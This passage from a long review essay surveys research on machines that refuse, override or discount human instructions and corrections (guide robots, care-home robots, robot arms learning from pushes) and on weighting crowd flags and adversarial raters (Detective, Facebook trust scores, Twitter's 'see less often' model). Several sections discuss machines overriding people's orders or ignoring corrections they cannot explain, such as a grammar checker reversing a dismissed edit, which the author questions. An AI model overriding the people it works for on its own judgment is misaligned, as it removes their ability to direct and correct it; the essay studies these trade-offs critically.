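In their model, only the person knows what she wants. More recent work on disobedient machines often starts from the opposite case, where the machine has information about a danger that the person can't see. The usual example is a guide dog, which refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to go.

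Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps for a robot in this position. It first needs standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe. It then interprets her instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against her aims and the standing goals, and responds to any conflict by asking, proposing an alternative or overriding her. For example, a guide robot might recognise that the next turn is safe but that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't use. If it proposes another route, it treats her order as evidence of where she wants to go and can still get her there.

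Some of Mirsky's examples are less persuasive. One is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But a lawyer may have chosen the wording deliberately, and her dismissal is good evidence that she did. Mirsky also proposes limits on such disobedience, saying that researchers should begin with settings in which the person and machine fully share their goals, define where the machine may act alone, and leave human designers in ultimate control.

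*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog and its handler as a game between a machine and a person. The person proposes a move, and the machine either carries it out or blocks it. She can tell which moves reach her goal, but only the machine can tell which of the others are harmful. It gains a point for blocking a harmful move and loses a point for blocking any other. If a safe path to the goal exists, the two reach the goal when both play optimally, because she can keep ordering moves that reach it and the machine loses a point each time it blocks one.

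Without a safe path, the two can end up in what the paper calls a safety trap, where the person can never reach her goal and the machine keeps earning points by blocking harmful moves. The machine has no reason to help her leave, since it is rewarded for blocking harm and not for progress. Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the machine needs no reward for reaching the goal, because designers can then concentrate on safety. That simplicity depends on the machine recognising every harmful move correctly. They acknowledge that real systems make mistakes, but the game doesn't include any, so it can't show what happens when the machine blocks a safe move.

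A real machine also has more choices than obeying or blocking. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) describes a simulated robot that can comply, ask for clarification, suggest something else or refuse in one of four styles. Each question the robot asks halves the noise in its estimate of the risk. Forbidding it to comply when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance, while training it with a penalty for violations made it more cautious and less productive. In a survey using written scenarios, people most trusted refusals that offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly for a crate too heavy for the robot to lift. The simulation calculates trust with a formula fitted to those ratings, so its results can't show how people would react to a robot that had refused them repeatedly over months.

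### Letting the person overrule a refusal

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should justify each refusal and that people should be able to override some of them. The user would have to show that she has the authority to override and accept liability for the result. She could override a refusal made for her own safety or because the order breaks a law or an ethical norm. If the machine refused in order to protect itself or its schedule, she could override it only in an emergency. She could never override a refusal that protects other people or the surroundings, or force the machine to attempt something impossible.

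These rules conflict in some of the paper's examples. In one, a machine refuses to send phishing emails. The user may override a refusal made on ethical grounds but not one that prevents harm to other people, and this refusal is both. In another, a robot guide dog refuses to lead a blind person in front of a car. The general rule lets her override a refusal made for her own safety, but Slavkovik and colleagues say she should not be able to override this one. An override is most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks, but here the robot has detected the car and she may be unaware of it.

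The cook is in a better position. Suppose the robot without the sleep feature refuses her order, explaining that the short corridor is quicker and she usually prefers it. She can see that this explanation leaves out the sleeping resident, so she repeats the order. If, after reading the explanation, she would repeat a mistaken order only one time in ten but would always repeat one she meant, her reply divides the odds in favour of the short corridor by 10. On the fifth day, that lowers them from 9 to 1 to 0.9 to 1, which is just low enough for the robot to obey.

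A few months later, the odds might be a million to one, and the same reply would reduce them only to a hundred thousand to one. A robot that treated her reply purely as evidence would still refuse. A robot with an override rule would take the long corridor however certain it was that she had made a mistake.

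## A robot arm that doubts the corrections it cannot explain

The care home robot without a sleep feature mistook a justified order for a slip. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect when none of its features explains what a person is doing. The robot is an arm with seven joints, and people complain about its path by pushing it onto a different one while it is moving.

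In the opening example, a person wants the arm to carry cups close to the table. The robot avoids hitting the table, but its model of what people care about doesn't include the cup's distance from the table. The person pushes the arm down. A push usually changes several things at once, so a robot that assumes every push concerns something in its model will find another explanation, perhaps that she wants the cup further from her laptop. It then changes a part of the path that she had no complaint about.

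### Situational confidence

Earlier methods for learning from pushes fixed β, the reliability parameter, in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the person's objective θ. It keeps a probability for every pair of values and updates them all by Bayes' rule after each push. High values of β become more probable if some objective makes the push a sensible choice; if none does, the push looks random and low values become more probable. The lower β is, the less the robot learns from the push.

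They call β situational confidence, because it now measures how well the robot's objectives explain the person's behaviour in the current situation. They also fix the overall size of the weights in θ, so the robot can't mistake weak preferences for a low β.

As an example of an update, suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want the cup low or far from the laptop, and that β is equally likely to be 0 or 3. She can push the arm down, push it away from the laptop or turn the cup upright. A correction that directly serves her objective is worth 1. Turning the cup upright also lowers it slightly, so it is worth 0.4 if she wants the cup low. Any other correction is worth 0.

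At β = 3, a person who wants the cup low pushes down with probability 0.82 and turns the cup with probability 0.14. Someone who cares about the laptop does each with probability 0.05. At β = 0 all three pushes have probability 0.33. After one downward push, the probability that she wants the cup low is therefore

(0.82 + 0.33) / (0.82 + 0.33 + 0.05 + 0.33) = 0.75.

After one turn of the cup, it is

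(0.14 + 0.33) / (0.14 + 0.33 + 0.05 + 0.33) = 0.55.

| What the person does | P(wants cup low) if β is fixed at 3 | P(wants cup low) if the robot estimates β | P(β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pushes down once | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Pushes down twice | over 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Turns the cup once | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Turns the cup twice | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

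Someone who turns the cup twice probably wants it upright, which neither objective includes. With β fixed, the robot becomes 90% sure that she wants it low. The robot that estimates β learns almost nothing about her objective, and its confidence falls. It also learns more slowly from pushes it can explain, because it has to consider that they might be random.

### Judging a push while the arm is moving

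The full calculation is too slow to run during a movement, so Bobu and colleagues use an approximation based on wasted effort:

1. The robot measures the push and bends its planned path in that direction.
2. It calculates how the bent path differs from the plan on each feature it knows.
3. It finds the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values.
4. It estimates β as k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)), where u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort.
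5. It converts this estimate into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, scales down the usual change in its weights if that probability is low, and plans a new path.

Suppose height is the only known feature, and a person pushes 3 units down and 0.5 sideways. Pushing 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm as much, so the difference in step 4 is 9.25 − 9 = 0.25. If she instead pushes 3 units sideways and 0.5 down, the difference is 9.25 − 0.25 = 9, and the estimate of β is 36 times lower. Wanting the cup lower doesn't explain most of the effort in the second push.

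The fifth step needs reference data to establish which values of β count as low. The researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once to change a specified feature: its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β as if the robot's model included only some of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting. Pushes to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from them.

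### Tests with demonstrations and pushes

Another 12 people guided the arm through whole movements, carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to the table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right objective for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every objective, as intended.

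Two other cases went less well. With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup near the table, a feature in the robot's model. Most people lowered the cup gradually, but the best path by the robot's formula dropped to the table at once, so a single demonstration looked noisy. All 12 demonstrations together still led the robot to the right objective.

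The main user study, with 12 participants, tested learning during the movement. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with a fixed β and with an estimated one, without knowing how either method worked. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, so that everyone had the same goal.

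When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret, measured as the difference in features between the arm's path and the desired one. The robot's weights also shifted less. When the robot knew the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, though a study of 12 people could miss a small loss. With the estimated β, participants reported significantly fewer signs of unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections. They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. These ratings are consistent with the method, which stops the robot from learning the wrong thing from a push but can't teach it to hold the cup upright.

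### A bump or an unknown concern

Low confidence (a low β) shows that the robot's objectives don't explain a push, but it doesn't show why the person pushed. She may have knocked the arm while reaching for a plate, or she may be keeping hot coffee away from a child, whom the robot's features don't represent. The robot should ignore the first push and act on the second, but both can produce the same low β.

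The more the parent repeats her correction, the more the robot discounts it. In the worked example, turning the cup a second time lowers the probability that β = 3 from 0.21 to 0.08. The real-time version estimates β afresh for each push, but it would discount each one for the same reason. A long record could distinguish bumps from deliberate corrections, since bumps should be scattered while a parent will push whenever the cup comes near the child. But the robot could detect that pattern only if it recorded where the child was, and it lacks that information.

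Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask what she meant by a correction, while one that receives occasional corrections as it works could dismiss those it can't explain. The second policy is risky when a missed concern is serious. If missing a real concern does 10 units of harm and asking a question that settles the matter does 0.5, asking is better whenever the chance of a real concern is above 5%. Situational confidence doesn't measure that chance, which depends on how often people bump the arm and how much the designers left out.

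The authors also acknowledge that the method can't tell a wrong set of objectives from a wrong model of the person. When the cup was gradually lowered, for example, the robot had the right objective but expected people to pursue it differently, so asking for a new feature would have been the wrong remedy.

The most basic limitation is that a rich set of objectives can explain almost any single push. The robot then mistakes a correction about an unknown concern for a slightly noisy correction about a known one, as it did with the laptop. To notice the mistake, it needs many varied corrections that no single objective can explain together. This complicates the advice of Milli and colleagues to err towards too many features, because extra features make it harder for the robot to notice that one is still missing.

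### Teaching the missing feature

In a follow-up, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use low confidence as a reason to ask for help. Their method, FERL, works as follows when someone pushes an arm that is carrying a cup over a laptop:

1. The robot estimates β for the push. If β is above a threshold, it updates its weights as usual.
2. If β is below the threshold, it asks the person for several "feature traces". For each one she places the arm where the problem is worst, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.
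3. A neural network learns a new feature whose value falls from about 1 to about 0 along each trace.
4. The robot adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push and uses it to set the weight.

The last step recovers information that a robot with a fixed list would discard. The traces also give a lot of information for little effort, because the network can compare every pair of positions in a trace. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces of that length contain more than 7,000.

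When an expert gave the traces on a real arm, FERL recovered the intended reward more accurately than a neural network trained on full demonstrations, in all three tasks and with any amount of data. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to random ones, and robots using them still learned better rewards than the network trained on demonstrations.

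But the researchers told these participants which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people can teach something they know only implicitly, as they would after pushing an arm on impulse. They also acknowledge that a concern such as comfort may be too abstract to demonstrate. Their algorithm also assumes that a push it can't explain was deliberate. If someone bumped the arm by accident, the robot would ask her for traces of a feature that didn't exist. Asking first whether she meant to push would fix this, since she knows the answer.

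*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends FERL to robots that start with no features and learn them one at a time. In a comparison on a real arm with a simulated person, however, the method from *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) did better than FERL when features were missing, even though the simulated person gave FERL ten traces for each missing feature.

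### Working out what a correction was about

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose another way to resolve the ambiguity of a push. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, so the robot cannot tell which of these the person wanted. They instead let her move objects in a virtual copy of the room while the robot repeats the same movement, so only the object she moved can explain the correction. She can also express preferences that no push can convey, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop wherever the arm is.

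In one test, a cup and a laptop stood side by side, and only the laptop mattered. Neither FERL nor any of the three new models learned this from movements of the arm. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one of the new models learned roughly the right feature, the other two marked too wide an area as undesirable, and FERL still failed. Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves, so it is not yet known whether ordinary users would choose equally informative edits.

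A robot can also ask about a feature it already knows. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study demonstrations in which a person keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The demonstrations can't settle which, because the model gives each feature its own β and multiplies it by the feature's weight, so a zero for either one predicts the same behaviour. Their robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about and asks her to demonstrate again with that feature in mind.

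Twelve people tried this with a real arm. The average score of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour instead. The gain depended on the robot giving more weight to the named feature when it learned from the new demonstrations. Without that weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature.

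The benefit was small, and explanations didn't reduce people's reported workload. Five participants preferred the explanations and five preferred watching the robot's behaviour. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, but in use it would have to find that feature itself. It can also only ask about features on its list, so the care home robot wouldn't find out about the sleeping resident this way.

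The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm moving objects. One model assumed that the person liked the arm's behaviour less and less until she intervened. Another assumed that she preferred each point on her corrected path to the corresponding point on the robot's plan. The first was better at predicting when people would intervene, with an average error of about a second, and the second was good at inferring where they wanted the object to go. A model combining the two did well at both, including for people whose corrections weren't in its training data.

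Timing could help to identify accidents, because accidental bumps happen whether or not the arm's behaviour has been getting worse. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't test this. The models also judge behaviour by a fixed set of features, such as progress and consistency of motion. If the arm moves a cup smoothly towards its destination but also towards a child, those features may show no decline before the parent pushes it away, and her push would look like an accident.

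## User flags on false news, checked by experts

A social network that collects flags on false news can send some of the stories to a fact-checker and find out which flags were right. The robot arm had no such check on a push that made no sense under its model, and could only discount it or ask the person what she meant. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm called Detective that uses the fact-checker's verdicts to learn how much weight to give each user's flags. The work started from a tool that Facebook had launched in Germany for reporting false stories.

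Detective works in rounds, each of which might be a day:

1. New stories appear and spread from user to user. Anyone who sees a story can flag it as false.
2. The algorithm estimates the probability that each unchecked story is false, based on who flagged it and who saw it without flagging it.
3. It multiplies that probability by the number of people who would still see the story if it stayed up, and sends the few highest-scoring stories to experts.
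4. The network removes the stories that the experts judge false and leaves the genuine ones to spread.
5. The algorithm compares each verdict with what every user who saw the story did, and updates its estimates of those users.

The goal is to reduce the number of people who see false news, not the number of flags. A story with a 56% chance of being false and 200 readers still to come scores 112 (0.56 × 200), so it goes to the experts before one with an 86% chance and 100 readers still to come, which scores 86.

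### Two error rates for each user

Detective estimates each user's probability of flagging a false story and her probability of flagging a genuine one. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of her flag. Both estimates are needed because users with the same overall accuracy can have very different ratios. Suppose half the stories are false. A user who flags 60% of the false stories and 50% of the genuine ones is right about 55% of the time, and so is a user who flags 10% of the false stories and 0.5% of the genuine ones. The first user's flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the second's has a ratio of 20.

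Suppose the algorithm starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a user then flags m of the n stories that experts have found to be false, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of (m + 1) / (n + 2) for the rate at which she flags false stories. The same formula applies to genuine stories. The table shows three users who have each seen ten genuine and ten false stories. The last two columns assume that a new story has a 20% chance of being false before anyone reacts to it.

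| User | Genuine stories flagged | False stories flagged | Estimated rates (genuine, false) | Likelihood ratio of a flag | P(false) after a flag | P(false) after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.17, 0.83 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Indiscriminate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contrary | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

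The algorithm ignores the indiscriminate user, which it couldn't have learned to do from her flags alone. The contrary user's flags are as informative as the careful user's, but they count in a story's favour. If the careful user flags a story and the contrary user sees it and doesn't, the odds that it is false rise 25-fold, which raises the probability from 20% to 86%. If both flag it, the flags cancel out and the probability stays at 20%.

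Most people scroll past most stories without judging them, and the model allows for this. For example, a user might consider only one story in a hundred, but flag 90% of the false stories she considers and 10% of the genuine ones. Like the reticent tenant, she gives strong evidence when she flags a story, because she is nine times as likely to flag a false one as a genuine one, and almost none when she stays silent. Learning this about her takes a long time. After experts have checked 100 false and 100 genuine stories that she saw, she will probably have flagged about one of them, and if it was false, the estimated ratio is only 2 instead of 9.

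Silence can also mislead the algorithm if a user's habits change. If the contrary user gets bored and stops flagging, the algorithm will keep raising its estimate that a story is false from 20% to 56% each time she scrolls past one, until enough new verdicts correct her record. The heating controller made a similar mistake when it disconnected its button and went on interpreting silence as before.

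### Why the algorithm has to check stories it would rather skip

A wrong estimate of a user can prevent the checks that would correct it. Suppose two new stories appear each day, each with a 50% chance of being false, and the experts have time to check one. The first story would reach 100 more people, and only a long-standing user known to be right 55% of the time has seen it. The second would reach 80 more, and only a newcomer has seen it, who is equally likely to be always right or always wrong.

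Averaging over the two possibilities gives the newcomer's flag a ratio of 1, so his flag doesn't affect the scores of an algorithm that uses this average. The algorithm scores the second story at 40 whether or not he flags it, and the first at 55 if the long-standing user flags it and 45 if she doesn't. It therefore sends the first story to the experts every day, never gets a verdict on a story the newcomer has seen, and never changes its estimate of him.

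This spares an average of 50 people a day from false news. An algorithm given the newcomer's type could infer from his behaviour whether the second story was false. It would check that story when it was false and the first story otherwise, sparing an average of 65 people a day. The difference of 15 is the daily regret, which adds up to 1,500 after 100 days. Checking the second story just once would have spared 10 fewer people on average that day, but it would have established the newcomer's type for all later days.

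Tschiatschek and colleagues use a pair of users like this to prove that any algorithm relying on a single best estimate of each user can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Detective avoids this problem with posterior sampling. Each round, it draws each user's rates at random from the range that the evidence still allows, then acts as if the draw were correct. In the example, it treats the newcomer as always right on half the days and always wrong on the other half. Either way, his behaviour has an even chance of marking the second story as false, so the algorithm should check one of his stories within about two days.

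The same method gives distrusted users a chance to regain trust. Suppose experts have checked three stories, and a user flagged the two genuine ones but not the false one. Her average ratio is 0.44, so her flags make a story less likely to get checked. But in 10% of draws, her rate for false stories is higher than her rate for genuine ones, and in those rounds her flag counts as evidence that the story is false. The contrary user in the table has a longer record, so this happens in only about one draw in 6,000. The algorithm experiments less as evidence accumulates, which is efficient if people don't change.

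But some users will deliberately change their behaviour. To protect a false story, a user can earn a good record by accurately flagging other false stories, then stay silent about that one. If the careful user did this, the estimate for that story would fall from 20% to 5%, and a few accomplices could keep it from reaching the experts at all.

Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that Detective's expected regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee applies to a simplified version in which blocking a story is only useful in the round it appears, and it includes a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of users. The paper's evidence that Detective learns quickly enough to be useful comes from a simulation.

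### A real network with simulated users

The simulation used a real map of 88,234 Facebook friendships among 4,039 users. Everything else was artificial, including the stories, their spread and the flagging. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new stories appeared, about a fifth of them false, and experts checked five. The researchers assigned each user at random to one of three types. Good users were right 90% of the time, spammers were wrong 90% of the time, and indifferent users were right half the time.

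Detective's average performance came close to that of a hypothetical algorithm that was given the list of false stories. As it learned about the users, it also caught up with an algorithm that was given their true rates from the start. Checking stories at random, or checking those that would spread furthest, did clearly worse. Detective was still effective when users considered only some of the stories they saw.

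In another test, the population contained only good users and spammers, in varying proportions. An algorithm that assumed everyone was right 60% of the time got worse as the share of spammers rose, while Detective remained effective even when spammers were the majority. Once the expert verdicts have shown which users are spammers, their flags are as informative as those of good users, because a good user's flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a spammer's has a ratio of 1/9.

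That makes these spammers easy to deal with. A hostile user who wanted to do damage would be unpredictable, or would lie only about the stories that mattered to her. The experts could also check five stories a round, and about five new stories were false, so they could have caught nearly all of them if they had known where to look. Few real fact-checking teams could check a fifth of everything people post. In the model, the experts' verdict is always correct. If real experts share a mistaken belief, the algorithm will learn to treat flags from users who know better as evidence that a story is true.

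### How many people are good at reporting?

In the simulation, a third of users were reliable and stayed that way. David Freeman, then at LinkedIn, looked for such users among the site's real members in *Can You Spot the Fakes?* (2017), a study of how well they identified fake accounts. According to Tschiatschek and colleagues' summary, only a small number had good accuracy that persisted over time.

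Persistence matters because many unskilled people will have good records by luck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 members have no skill and are right half the time, while 100 are right 90% of the time. If each reports three accounts, about 1,250 unskilled members and 73 skilled ones will have perfect records, so only about one perfect record in 18 belongs to a skilled member. A system that gave extra weight to everyone with a perfect record would mostly be rewarding luck. Detective's prior should reflect this, because treating every rate as equally likely is far too generous if skilled reporters are rare.

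Freeman's result suggests that a real platform would have far fewer useful reporters than the simulation did, and would have to collect long records to find them. But the result is about fake accounts, and people might be better or worse at judging false stories.

The share of reports that are correct is a poor guide to reporters' skill. According to *An Application of Random Walk on Fake Account Detection Problem* (2019), staff at the social network Tuenti had to review well over 10,000 reports a day, and only about 5% of the accounts they reviewed were fake. If 1% of all Tuenti accounts were fake, a report raised the odds that an account was fake about fivefold, as much as the careful user's flag does, but if 5% were fake, the reports carried no information. Tuenti would have had to check some unreported accounts to find out which was the case.

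### Facebook's score for people who flag

Facebook has used something like Detective's approach. The Washington Post's *Facebook rating trustworthiness of users* (2018) reported that the company had spent a year developing a score between zero and one for users' trustworthiness. Tessa Lyons, the product manager for fighting misinformation, said that people often reported a story as false because they disagreed with it or wanted to hurt a particular publisher. In AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018), Facebook denied having an overall reputation score but confirmed that it rated how reliable people were when they reported false news. It used the rating as one of many signals to decide which posts fact-checkers should see first.

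In an email quoted in MarTech's *Facebook to WaPo*, Lyons explained that if a fact-checker confirmed that an article someone had reported was false, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who reported articles indiscriminately. This approach treats reports as evidence and uses fact-checkers' findings to judge how reliable they are. According to Silicon Republic's *Facebook denies giving its users ‘trustworthiness’ scores*, only people who had flagged something as false news received a score. Detective, by contrast, also learns from users who see a false story and don't flag it.

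Facebook didn't disclose its formula for scoring users, but RNZ's *Facebook gives users trustworthiness score* (2018), a republished BBC report, gives an example. Someone who made one complaint that proved right would score higher than someone who made many complaints of which only some were right. Detective could rank them the other way round. A user whose only record is one confirmed flag has a ratio of 1.3, while a user who flagged 40 of 50 false stories and 10 of 50 genuine ones has a ratio of 3.7, although a fifth of her flags were wrong. If Facebook scored people only by the share of their reports that proved right, it would have favoured people who had reported hardly anything.

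Neither approach deals well with the people Lyons described who target a publisher. Suppose a user is right 90% of the time about most stories but flags everything from one newspaper, which supplies a tenth of what she sees. Overall she flags 91% of false stories and 19% of genuine ones, so her ratio is 4.8. Her ratio for stories from that newspaper should be 1. Three users like her could raise the estimate for one of its genuine stories from 20% to 96%, because the calculation multiplies their ratios as if they had judged it independently. Keeping a separate record of each user's flags for each publisher would fix this, but most users would never have enough checked flags for one.

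The damage is limited because a flag only decides what the experts look at. They would find the story genuine, it would stay up, and the three users would lose some of their influence. The network would have wasted one check. Vernal (2011), in *Using Feedback to Shape Distribution*, described an earlier case in which Facebook acted on feedback without such a check. Facebook's systems automatically disabled any app that received too much negative feedback, and a change to those systems gave certain kinds of feedback too much weight. As a result, the company mistakenly disabled some apps, including ones that developers relied on for their businesses.

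Using flags to choose which stories to check makes the checked stories unrepresentative. Suppose a user flags 90% of the false stories she sees and 10% of the genuine ones, and experts check half of the stories she flags but only a tenth of the others. Among the checked stories, she will have flagged 98% of the false ones and 36% of the genuine ones. She is really 9 times as likely to flag a false story as a genuine one, but among the checked stories the ratio is only 2.7. Detective is open to this error because it counts only checked stories, though one person's flag rarely has so much influence when hundreds of people see a story. Sending the experts a few stories chosen at random would give a fairer estimate and catch some false stories that nobody had flagged.

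A researcher warned in The Conversation's *Facebook has introduced a user trustworthiness score* that a secret score might put people off flagging, while a public one might look like a way to shame those who flagged incorrectly. If careful users are the first to stop, the remaining flags will be less reliable.

### Inverting raters without an expert

Expert checks are expensive, so it would be useful to learn which raters to trust from their answers alone. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* for robots that learn from people's comparisons of two recorded movements. Their method, TTP, learns one reward function for everyone and a trust value for each rater. Trust replaces β in the formula for choices, but the method expects it to be negative for some raters. If one movement's reward is 2 higher than the other's, a rater with a trust of 1 prefers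 it 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 prefers it half the time, and one with a trust of −1 prefers it 12% of the time. TTP can learn as much from the third rater as from the first by inverting her answers.

Because of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, the comparisons can't show whether the raters are honest or are all lying about the opposite goal. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, and they build the assumption into the way training begins:

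1. Every movement starts with the same reward and every rater with the same positive trust.
2. The first update therefore counts all raters equally, and the larger side determines which movements start to look better.
3. Raters who agree with this emerging reward gain trust, those who consistently disagree move towards negative trust, and those who answer at random stay near zero.
4. The reward is updated again with the new trust values, and both continue to change together.

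In tests with simulated raters, the method worked in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it failed in all 200 runs: it learned the reverse of the true reward and inverted the reliable rater's feedback. When training began with large random rewards instead, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs with a reliable majority, because the random rewards had set a direction before any rater had influenced it.

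When the assumption held, reversing an adversary's answers was often better than ignoring them. In a simulated robot task where one of four raters was an adversary, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that gave all raters equal weight hardly ever succeeded. In a walking task with few comparisons, replacing a rater who answered at random with a consistent adversary raised the robot's score from 263 to 533, and similar swaps helped in three of four cases. An adversary who lied only some of the time was less useful, and TTP mostly ignored her answers.

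All of these raters were also simulated, and each had one trust value covering every kind of comparison, so someone who lied about only one publisher would be as much of a problem here as for Detective. The method also assumes that reliable raters outnumber adversaries, which may be hard to meet on a social network. The reliable raters don't need to be a majority of everyone, because raters who answer at random have little effect on which side wins. But if skilled reporters are as rare as Freeman found, a small organised group could outnumber them.

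Detective could cope with a hostile majority because its verdicts came from outside the crowd. Hosseini and colleagues leave outside verdicts to future work, but their analysis suggests that a few might be enough. If the raters' comparisons have narrowed the possibilities to one reward function and its reverse, a trusted person only has to decide which is right. Two comparisons from someone who is right 90% of the time, if both supported the same function, would favour it by 81 to 1.

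## Twitter: the "see less often" button and Community Notes

Twitter, now called X, has built two systems that interpret users' reactions. One estimates whether a user values a recommended post, and the other estimates whether people with differing views find a volunteer's correction helpful. Detective could learn how far to trust each user because fact-checkers identified which stories were false, but X's systems use no expert verdicts and rely on assumptions instead.

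### A complaint that the model never doubts

Recommendation systems usually predict whether a user will click on, like or reply to a post, then add up the predictions using hand-chosen weights. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a user may reply to a post because it made her angry, or click on it only to find out what it is. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable V and estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did.

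They tried this on notifications that recommended posts to millions of Twitter users. A user could open a notification from her phone's home screen or click on it in a tab of the app, where she could also press "See less often". The model's central assumption concerns that button:

P(V = 1 | user pressed "See less often") = 0

The model assumes that users never press "see less often" on a notification they value, so a press has an infinite likelihood ratio as evidence that they don't value it. The model doesn't assume the converse, that users value whatever they don't complain about. It also requires that a press carries information about value whatever else users did, and that pressing doesn't affect their other behaviour.

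The estimation then goes as follows:

1. The designers draw a network showing which behaviours depend on which. For example, a user can't reply to a post before clicking on or opening the notification.
2. They set the prior probability that a user values a notification at 0.5.
3. They compare notifications sent at random with those an algorithm chose. They assume that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, and work out how often users click on or open notifications of each kind.
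4. They use the assumption about the button to calculate how often users press it on notifications they don't value, depending on whether they clicked or opened them first.
5. They use the rate of presses that accompanies each other behaviour, such as replying, to infer how often that behaviour goes with value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. Suppose also that they value none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. The click rate is then 7% for notifications they don't value, and it must be 13% for those they do value to give an average of 10% for the chosen ones. A click on a chosen notification therefore means a 65% chance (13/20) that the user valued it.

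Now suppose users press "See less often" after 1.4% of clicks. These presses must all come from the 35% of clicked notifications that users didn't value, so users press the button on 4% of those (1.4%/0.35). If users press it after only 0.28% of replies, they didn't value about 7% of the notifications they replied to (0.28%/4%), so a notification that gets a reply has about a 93% chance of being valued.

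These invented rates reproduce the results for clicks and replies that Milli and colleagues obtained from three days of real data:

| What the user did | Probability that she valued the notification | Same, in an earlier version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 | 0 |
| Clicked on it | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Opened it from the home screen | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Spent a long time in the app afterwards | 0.72 | 0.16 |
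| Watched the video | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Replied | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Liked the post | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Retweeted it | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Stayed on it for over 20 seconds | 0.99 | 0.30 |

In the earlier version, most behaviours counted against a notification because their probabilities were below the starting value of 0.5. That version also had no link between clicking and complaining. But people often look at a post before complaining about it, so complaints are more common after a click. If the model in the example had used a press rate of 2% for all unwanted notifications, the 1.4% rate after clicks would have produced an estimate that 70% of clicked notifications were unwanted. Milli and colleagues investigated the odd results and added the link.

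The final version can discount engagement in ways that fixed weights can't. If a user opened a notification from her home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that she valued it is 0.91. If she clicked on it inside the app and then stayed just as long, the probability is 0.64, about the same as for a click alone. She was already using the app, so the time she spent there is weak evidence of whether she valued the notification.

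The model assigns zero probability to a user valuing a post once she presses "See less often", even if she had already liked and retweeted it. But she may enjoy a friend's posts and want fewer notifications about them, which is what the button's label offers. The general method allows a small probability instead of zero, though someone would still have to estimate it.

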